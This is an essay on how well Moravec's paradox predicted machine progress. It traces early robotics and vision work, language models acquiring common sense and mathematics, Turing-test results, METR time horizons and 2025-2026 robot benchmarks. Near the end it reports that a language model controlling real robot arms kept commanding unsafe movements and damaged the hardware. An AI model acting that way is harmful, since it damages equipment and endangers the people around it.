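# How well Moravec's paradox predicted the progress of language models and robots

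## What Moravec, Brooks and Minsky claimed, 1982 to 1998

Moravec's paradox is the claim that the reasoning tasks people find hard are easier to automate than the perception and movement people find easy. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who published it in 1988. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held versions of it around the same time. Both worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

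In this debate, abstract reasoning means step-by-step thought over symbols, as in chess, algebra and theorem proving. Sensorimotor skills combine sensing and movement, and include seeing, hearing, touching, walking and grasping. Moravec and Minsky also counted common sense as hard for machines, meaning the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that people learn without being explicitly taught. The claim that abstract reasoning is easier for machines implies that they should do good mathematics well before they can clear a table.

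### Hours to pick up a block

By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) calls the result a "shock". The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed outright.

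Mobile robots were no quicker. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) described Shakey, a Stanford Research Institute robot from about 1970 that needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a room with clean walls and a few large, smooth objects. The Stanford Cart, which Moravec programmed, computed for about 15 minutes before each one-metre move. It took five hours to cross a large room, which was as long as its batteries lasted.

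Minsky had the same trouble with children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he recalled the block-building robot that he and his colleague Seymour Papert began in the late 1960s. Building it took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. The robot had to use its camera to find the edges of the blocks and recognise its own hand. Because vision proved unreliable, they added programs that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check that things were where they seemed to be. The robot even needed separate machinery for the rule against taking a block out of the tower to build the tower higher, which no adult would think of as a rule.

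The best-known statement of the paradox is in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that getting computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests is "comparatively easy", but that getting them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old is "difficult or impossible". In 1991 he estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal to a person in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, the control of movement and the common-sense knowledge that goes with them.

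Calculations of pi illustrate the arithmetic end of that scale. William Shanks spent several years computing pi by hand to 707 digits, published in 1873, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. To illustrate the lack of common sense in computers, Moravec described a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

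The evidence is weakest for the middle of the scale. In a history of the disputes within artificial intelligence, Newell (1983) reported that the theorem provers of the early 1970s could handle only trivial tasks and that real mathematics seemed as far off as ever. He had co-written one of the first such programs, so he had no reason to understate their abilities. By then machines had shown skill only at board games and textbook logic, which was too narrow a basis for the paradox's claim about reasoning in general.

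### The evolutionary argument

Moravec based his explanation on the ages of human skills. In 1984 he estimated that the senses and muscle control had been developing for a billion years, common-sense reasoning for about a million, and deep abstract thought for only a few thousand years of culture, so he considered abstract thought "little more than a parlor trick". By 1988 he had raised his estimate for abstract thought to up to 100,000 years. The revision doesn't affect his argument, because both figures are tiny compared with a billion years.

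Animals that saw and moved badly died, so over that time natural selection organised large parts of the brain efficiently for seeing and moving. Nothing comparable has happened for algebra, which people do slowly and with many mistakes, using brain tissue that is poorly organised for it.

Engineers measure machines against people. The more efficiently the brain does something, the more computing power a machine needs to equal a person at it. Machines should therefore catch up with people first on the skills that evolved most recently, which the brain performs least efficiently. This surprises people because everyone can see and walk, so those skills look easy.

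Moravec supported the point about waste with a thought experiment. If one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons were rewired as an adding circuit, they could sum a thousand numbers a second. If the whole brain were wired that way, it would add a hundred thousand times faster than a typical computer of 1984. People are much slower because evolution did not arrange their neurons for arithmetic, though the neurons are capable of it.

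That example shows that people are poor at arithmetic compared with what their neurons could do. If the same is true of reasoning in general, machines should match people at it early. Moravec also made a stronger claim, which the example does not support, when he wrote in 1991 that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting "in an absolute sense". That claim implies that even reasoning too hard for nearly all mathematicians should take little computation.

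### From the retina to the brain

If efficiency alone explains the paradox, it should be possible to estimate how much computing power a machine needs to match the brain. Moravec (1998) did so in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, submitted in December 1997, measuring the power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job.

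The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports whether there is an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina handles about ten images a second:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

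The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, matching it would take 100,000 times the retina's 1,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's earlier estimate for the brain, which appeared in *Mind Children* and which he repeated in 1991, was ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, a tenth of his later figure. His estimate for the retina stayed the same, but he raised the multiplier from retina to brain from 10,000 to 100,000. He scaled by volume, but he also gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his later figure. A still earlier version, from 1984, contains an arithmetic error: it converts 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour instead of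 36 million.

Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain in two ways. The first used memory. Computers had long carried about one megabyte per MIPS, and if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits the estimate. The second used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up. That is a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. He may have been right, but nobody had measured the fraction, so the match with Deep Blue is weak support for the estimate.

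The same paper reports that the computing power available to a typical artificial intelligence program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because laboratories bought cheaper machines and shared them among more people. By 1998 it had reached about 500 MIPS. Chess was the visible exception because its prestige attracted computer companies, and Deep Blue had about 6,000 times the computing power of an ordinary robot program. Computers mastered chess before vision partly because chess was easier and partly because IBM paid for the work, but the history up to 1997 doesn't show how much each contributed.

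### Brooks, Minsky and the slogan

Brooks took the argument from the evolutionary timetable further than Moravec did. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that mobility, vision and survival in a changing world are "the hard tasks", which took up nearly all of evolution's time. Language, expert knowledge and reason evolved late and quickly, so he concluded that they must be "pretty simple" once a creature can sense and act. He therefore advised engineers to build a complete robot with the competence of an insect, have it rely on its sensors instead of a stored description of the world, and then add abilities.

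This argument has a gap, because a skill that evolution added quickly to creatures that could already sense and act may be easy for them without being out of reach for a machine that can do neither. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a practical version of this objection in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), a reply to Brooks. He argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient, even for someone who wants complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are cheaper and need less specialist skill.

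Moravec also favoured robots, but less insistently. In 1984 he called the bottom-up route "the surest bet" but allowed that the traditional top-down approach might reach common sense by itself, given large enough computers. He thought the two would most likely meet in the middle. In 1991 he expected robotics to bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems, and he listed neural nets among the fads of the 1980s that had produced showcase demonstrations and then stalled. By 1998 he was more willing to rely on learning, because programs were gaining more adjustable parameters than programmers could tune by hand. He imagined that large computers at the factory would process training data and copy the results into many small robots.

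Minsky wrote in *Easy Things Are Hard* that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." He argued that conscious attention comes in mainly when the mind's other systems start to fail, so people notice the clumsy processes and miss the intricate ones that work. This explains why the paradox is surprising without assuming anything about how long ago a skill evolved. It implies that people's sense of what is simple is a bad guide, but it doesn't rank skills by difficulty.

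Minsky also drew the line between easy and hard problems in a different place, counting language understanding as hard even when no robot was involved. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he agreed that logical deduction had always looked easy to program, but he objected to dividing minds into a logical half for machines and an intuitive half for people. He argued that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of a great thinker. He cited a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965 to solve algebra word problems. Students find the equations easier than the sentences around them, and Bobrow's program handled the sentences with a couple of hundred tricks, such as guessing that "is" means "equals".

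In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker summarised these claims as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", and predicted which jobs were safe from automation. His examples of abilities that seem easy but are hard included recognising a face, lifting a pencil and answering a question.

### What Newell called a myth

Newell dismissed the idea as a "myth" in 1983. Of the statements that made it famous, only Minsky's essay is earlier. Newell used the word on page 199 of his chapter, in a history of two rival camps, and a reader who sees it out of context may mistake it for a refutation.

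According to Newell, one group of researchers between 1955 and 1965 described intelligence with continuous quantities, in networks loosely modelled on nerves, and worked on recognising letters, speech and images. The other group wrote programs that manipulated symbols and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. This second group thought recognition was shallow. Newell wrote that because of this view, a myth grew up that the higher reasoning functions were easy to automate and the functions people share with animals were very difficult. In this myth, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was "an add-on".

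Newell offered no experiment against it. He proposed an alternative in a single sentence, that each camp's task was the one most easily approached with the class of systems the camp had adopted. If that is right, a task's difficulty depends on the kind of machine, and a change of method could change which tasks are hardest, whatever their evolutionary history. This is a serious rival to Moravec's account, though Newell did not develop it. A few pages later he conceded part of the pattern, noting that the early programs managed chess, symbolic integration and the analogies in IQ tests but could not do the "presumably trivial tasks" of common sense.

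### The landscape of human competence

Moravec's 1998 paper compares human competence to a landscape in which height represents how good people are at something. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Computer performance is a flood that began to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when calculating machines displaced human clerks, and had reached the foothills by 1997. He cited Deep Blue and EQP, a theorem prover that in 1996 ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century if it kept rising at the same rate.

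Moravec's image of rising water assumes, as he said openly, that the potential of computers "extends uniformly" over all tasks. If methods or data suit some tasks better than others, machines can master a task on a peak before one in the foothills. The map also doesn't show which peaks will flood first, so it can't be used to predict whether machines will master social interaction or hand-eye coordination first. But Moravec did place open conversation at the very top, since he expected machines to interact as intelligently as any person on any subject only once the highest peaks were covered.

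### Five predictions

People have used "Moravec's paradox" to mean all of these claims at once, which makes it hard to say whether it was correct. It can be split into five predictions, each of which can be right or wrong independently of the others.

| Prediction | Claim | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Machines master abstract reasoning before sensorimotor skills | Machines reach expert level in mathematics or games well before robots match an ordinary person at moving and handling things | Robots get there first, or at about the same time |
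| Grouping | Common sense and social skill belong with the hard tasks | Machines acquire them late, at about the time robots become dexterous | Machines acquire them along with abstract reasoning, long before dexterity |
| Cause | Evolutionary age sets the difficulty, and computing power overcomes it | Old skills yield together as hardware nears Moravec's figures | With ample hardware some old skills yield and others do not, or the bottleneck is something else |
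| Route | Robots must come first | Broad intelligence grows out of machines that sense and move | It appears in machines without bodies |
| Dates | Hardware to match a brain is cheap in the 2020s, and the peaks go under by about 2048 | Hardware and abilities arrive within a few years of those dates | Either arrives decades early or late |

Moravec's claim about the order in which machines gain abilities described what had already happened when he published it, so only what machines learned afterwards can test it. On the route to common sense, Brooks held that a machine needs a body, while Moravec only bet that robotics was the way there. A bodiless machine with common sense would therefore refute Brooks's claim but show only that Moravec had bet wrong. Moravec's dates need the most care because he kept revising them. In 1984 he put human equivalence only twenty years away, in 1991 he laid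 out a timetable of robot generations running to mid-century, and the 2020s date in the later paper is for the hardware alone.

Moravec's claim about the order in which machines would gain abilities is also in tension with Brooks's view that reasoning depends on a foundation of sensing and acting. If Brooks was right, machines should not get very far with reasoning while robots are still clumsy. A machine that could prove new theorems but not pick up a cup would be strong evidence for Moravec's ordering, and equally strong evidence that reasoning did not need the foundation Brooks wanted to build first.

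## Vision, common sense and conversation are learned from data, 2012 to 2025

Of the tasks Moravec said were hard for machines, recognising things in pictures was one of the first they mastered. They used neural networks, which he had listed among the fads of the 1980s. For decades programmers had written rules by hand for finding edges, corners and shapes, as Minsky's group did for its block-building robot. From 2012 most researchers stopped writing such rules and let networks learn from labelled photographs what to look for.

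Such a network is a stack of layers, and each layer combines the numbers from the layer below using adjustable weights. For every training photograph, the network computes a score for each possible label. The training procedure calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in these scores and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce that error. After millions of these corrections, the lower layers respond to edges and patches of colour and the higher layers respond to wheels, fur or faces, although nobody wrote a detector for any of them.

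Researchers measured progress with an annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels for each new picture, and it made an error if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with 60 million weights. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 a much deeper network from Microsoft had cut the rate to 3.6%. Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford researcher, practised the categories and then took the test himself, with an error rate of about 5.1%.

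The comparison with Karpathy slightly overstates the machines' ability. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, which most people can't tell apart, and it doesn't test whether a program can judge how far away a cup is or where to grip it. But recognition had been a standard example of the paradox, and Pinker's list of deceptively easy abilities began with recognising a face. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace program correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person 97.35% of the time, within a fraction of a percentage point of the human score.

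This success came years before machines did any serious mathematics, so it is a counterexample to the prediction that reasoning comes first. It also separated skills that Moravec had grouped together. Millions of labelled photographs existed for teaching a machine to recognise a cup, but there was no comparable data for teaching it to pick one up, even though both look like parts of the same ancient ability.

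### Common sense from text

Moravec grouped common sense with perception, and in 1991 he saw no easy way to write it into a program. Each new fact can interact with all the others, so he expected the details of everyday life to produce more combinations than the computers of the time could handle. At the Cyc project in Austin, Texas, staff were writing facts about everyday objects and actions as sentences of logic. Moravec reported that they estimated they would need over a hundred million.

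Language models acquire such facts without anyone listing them. Training software cuts a huge body of text into short pieces, and for each position the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the piece that actually came next more probable. A model continuing a story about a glass falling on a stone floor predicts better if its weights encode, in some form, that glass breaks. Knowing what people do at funerals, or why someone might carry an umbrella, improves prediction in the same way. Companies then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

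The early results were patchy. For 25 years, Pinker had opened his introductory psychology course by showing that the best artificial intelligence lacked common sense, and in February 2023 he feared that ChatGPT had made the lecture obsolete. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, he credited it with knowing that goldfish don't wear underpants. But when he asked whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, it replied that the question did not specify this. He concluded that ChatGPT did not grasp that the dead stay dead, because it had never come across text that made this explicit.

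Current models answer the Mabel question correctly. They may have seen the answer, which has been in print for years, but they also handle new versions with other people and times. Pinker's explanation looks wrong, because later models learned, mostly from text, that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in between, even though people still hardly ever write this down. Other sources of improvement include training on problems with checkable answers and letting models work through a question before replying.

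Pinker had a stronger case that people learn very differently from language models. He estimated that ChatGPT was trained on half a trillion words, which would take a person 15,000 years to read at eight hours a day. No child needs that much, so the success of text prediction is weak evidence about how people acquire common sense.

### Five minutes of conversation

Moravec put open conversation at the top of his landscape of human competence. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of it in 1950. In his test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Jones and Bergen ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator chatted with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

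The machines were two recent language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B), an older one (GPT-4o), and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators were paying attention. Some versions received only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes short messages, uses some slang and doesn't know much about the world.

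| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

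Although the models depended on a persona to pass, Jones and Bergen argue that they could not win just by avoiding obvious mistakes, because each verdict compared the machine directly with a real person. The persona also shows that hiding knowledge had become part of the difficulty, since not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human. Interrogators mostly tested the social skills that Moravec had expected machines to acquire last. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

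Conversing with an untrained judge for five minutes is still a much easier test than Moravec's, which was to converse as intelligently as any person on any subject. Typed chat also leaves out tone of voice, faces and gestures. Even so, the grouping prediction fails for common sense and written conversation, because machines acquired both at about the same time as they became good at mathematics, while robots still had trouble with laundry.

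### Borrowed bodies

None of these models had a body, although Brooks had expected language and reason only in machines that could already sense and act. His side can reasonably reply that the models learned from people who did have bodies, and whose writing about things like dropped glasses and heavy suitcases records what they learned by using them. On this view, reasoning still depends on experience of the physical world, and the models got that experience second-hand.

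Ma and Narayanan (2026) give part of this reply in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, where they call language "the most reflective and abundant signal of human perception and belief". Unlike Brooks, they argue that a digital environment with consistent rules can provide the grounding an intelligent system needs. Grounding here means that the system's symbols are tied to something outside themselves. A program that writes code, runs it and checks the output gets real feedback without a body. They accept that physical intuition may need a body, but deny that intelligence needs physical intuition.

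The reply supports only a weaker claim than Brooks's. Brooks advised engineers on what to build first, and those who ignored his advice built systems with language and common sense sooner. The weaker claim, that reasoning ultimately depends on somebody's bodily experience, is much harder to test because language models learn from text written by people with bodies.

Robot builders have since begun to reverse the order Brooks recommended. The roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that they now start from models trained on text and images. Before it sees any demonstrations, such a model encodes what a teapot is and that someone might want to fill it with water, but not how to make the movements. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, similarly argued that language models could give a robot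 basic reasoning about objects and directions but could not determine what voltages to send to its motors. Written descriptions of pouring tea leave out what the muscles do because people can't put that into words.

### Robots over the same years

In June 2015, a few months after image-recognition programs first beat Karpathy's score, the American defence research agency DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators helped over a deliberately poor radio link. Three of the 23 teams finished the course, and the winner took about 45 minutes. Many robots fell, some of them while trying to open the door. In 2024 Popular Science illustrated its article *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* with a video compilation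 of the falls.

OpenAI worked on robots too, and in 2019 it showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. In 2021 its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that the company had closed its robotics team. He explained that progress was very fast in areas with plenty of data, which robotics lacked. Lambert made the same complaint two years later, pointing out that researchers can scrape text from the internet but have to build robot datasets themselves.

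Walking was an exception, because a robot can practise it in simulation. Researchers reward a simulated robot for moving in the right direction and penalise it for falling or wasting energy, and a learning program adjusts the robot's policy (the network that turns sensor readings into movements) to earn more reward. They vary the friction of the ground and the weight of the body so that the policy doesn't depend on the details of one simulation, then copy the policy into a real robot. A group at ETH Zurich used this approach to get a four-legged robot across mud, snow and rubble in 2020. A year later, Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of robots at once on a single graphics card and needed less than four minutes to train a policy to walk on flat ground.

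Moravec had described the principle in 1991. His third generation of robots, which he dated to 2020–2030, would practice cooking beef Stroganoff in a simulated copy of the owner's kitchen. Each time the robot's simulated elbow hit a cabinet, the software would adjust its program as if the collision were real. This was a good forecast of both the method and the date. He also warned that building good simulators would take a large community of patient researchers, because the simulators would need to include details such as the force needed to turn a tap.

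His warning helps explain why robots learned walking before housework. A simulator for walking mainly needs rigid legs and ground to push against, but small physical details matter more when a robot handles objects. In an example from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, reported in Popular Science, a robot pushes a bottle across a table the same way every time, yet the bottle ends up in slightly different places, partly because of tiny irregularities in the surface. So robots did not learn to walk and to handle objects at the same time either, though Moravec attributed the difficulty of both to the same long evolutionary history.

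### What the experts expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, when vision had improved enormously but language models had not, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited everyone who had published at the field's two main conferences the year before, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. For each of 32 tasks, a random subset of them estimated when AI would be able to do it. The median below is the year by which their combined forecast gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible.

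| Task | Median forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | about 2022 | Not achieved: robots are reliable but too slow |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | about 2028 | Achieved in April 2026, over a longer distance |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | Achieved in December 2025, with extra time |
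| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | about 2060 | Proving achieved in 2026; choosing is less clear |

Robots looked as if they might learn to fold laundry on schedule. In October 2022 Michigan Public (2022) reported on SpeedFolding, a two-armed system that folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour with a 93% success rate, where earlier systems had managed three to six. Since then robots have become much more dependable. The American company Sunday reports that its robot Memo folds laundry with a 99.1% success rate without extra training. According to humanoid.guide, Memo's median fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds, and it was working in homes it hadn't seen before. That is about 27 garments an hour, slightly fewer than SpeedFolding managed. Michigan Public quotes a dry cleaner's estimate that a person folds an average load in 20 minutes, about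 the time Memo would take to fold nine garments.

In autumn 2026 Memo also folded 1,860 garments in the homes of 20 test customers. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that, according to Sunday, it needed no remote operator for 99.8% of the working time. Speed remains the problem even for a specialised machine. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French company Gobano that folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's output. The survey's task, folding laundry in general as fast as a shop employee, is therefore almost five years overdue.

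Robots beat the fastest humans in a street race earlier than expected. A self-steering two-legged robot from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The human record was about 57 minutes. The robot averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, a distance the fastest humans need more than 12 and a half minutes to run. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes to finish the half-marathon.

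The mathematicians' tasks came even earlier relative to the forecast. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company's theorem-proving system, AxiomProver, solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam exam. It finished eight within the exam time, and one proof took 518 minutes to generate. By May, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) was reporting that Axiom's research proofs had been published, and AI systems have since proved much harder theorems. The survey's tasks also included coming up with the theorems, but in January Axiom still described people posing the problems and machines finding the proofs.

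The experts had predicted that both physical tasks would come before both mathematical ones, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. Of the four possible pairings of a physical task with a mathematical one, the paradox predicted the order correctly in three. The Putnam came before the race, and both kinds of mathematics came before laundry. The experts were right only that a robot would win a street race before machines routinely produced publishable theorems. They may have judged mathematics by how hard people find it, the mistake Minsky and Moravec had warned about.

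This comparison favors the paradox, but only slightly. The Putnam result came just four months before the race, and only three of the 32 tasks on the list involved a robot body (the third was assembling any LEGO set). The paradox also doesn't explain why robots could run before they could fold clothes. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) gives a simpler reason: a running track is predictable and the finish line doesn't move, whereas a shirt changes shape as soon as the robot picks it up.

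## Robots and language models compared, 2025 and 2026

Testing the predictions about order and dates requires more examples than laundry, a street race and two kinds of mathematics. A wider comparison is difficult because researchers usually rate language models by how hard a problem they can solve, and robots by how often they succeed at one fixed task.

### Twenty-seven hours of skilled work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by the time it takes a person. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they need. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

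log-odds of success = β × (log₂ H − log₂ T)

Here T is the time the task takes a person, and H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope β is larger when success falls faster as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

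In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

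The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for a model released early that year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's set then contained few tasks long enough to test the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The gains since March 2025 are therefore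 more impressive, because they came on the harder part of the scale.

Models do worse on work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, although the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". The research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long when estimated from benchmarks as when OpenAI measured them on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

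These results limit what the 27-hour figure can show about office work. They matter less for the paradox, which is about abstract reasoning, where the models have a much stronger record. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November it released an AI-generated proof about how many arithmetic operations are needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the number grows as n to the power 9/4, whereas many researchers had expected the power to be 2. That month AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime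 numbers that had been open since 1859.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Newell's 1983 judgment that theorem provers managed only trivial tasks no longer applies.

### Brackets, bowls and peanut butter

Robots have improved quickly too, and some now work on production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that ran Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the right container. One model kept track of the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but Google did not disclose how many attempts this covered, how long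 the trial lasted or whether the robot kept pace with the line (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that its performance dropped little when it moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). That is good evidence that a robot can learn one job in one place. Results on other tasks were more mixed. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model succeeded 29% of the time on the mug task and never on the other two.

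In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested robots on Benjie Holson's proposed "robot olympics" of everyday chores, which has bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots going through a self-closing door, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. The company reached gold in three categories and silver in the other two. One gold task was impossible because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. Another was peeling an orange, for which the robot needed a tool that the rules didn't allow.

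The robots were less reliable than the medals suggest. On average they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. The company had also collected new training data for each task, usually less than nine hours. A comparison model trained on the same data, but without earlier training on robots, never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. So broad earlier training on physical tasks helped a great deal, even on tasks that robots had not done before.

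### Language models at the controls

General language models can also control robots directly, without that broad robot training. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), several of them operated a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Simulations leave out imperfections that matter a lot on real robots, such as an arm that sags or a camera that shifts slightly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra beat all 40 published robot policies on 42 simulated tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model on real arms, they stopped after 33 trials because it kept commanding unsafe movements and damaged the hardware.

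Leet and colleagues ran their own tests of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks were stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each model received pictures of the workspace from three cameras. At every step it chose a position, an angle and a grip width for each hand, then received new pictures after the arms had moved. It had 40 steps to finish the task, and each version of a model made 20 attempts at each task.

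The best models averaged scores of 45% to 48%, with credit for partial progress. They usually identified the right next step and how to recover from a mistake, but ran out of actions or did something irreversible, such as knocking an object off the table. Weaker models closed the gripper on nothing in up to 64% of grasp attempts. The stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials. They checked their grip by trying to lift the bowl, because the gripper's sensor couldn't distinguish a thin wall from empty air. In 180 trials with the bottles, the models stood one bottle upright six times and never managed two, but the bottles were almost out of the arms' reach.

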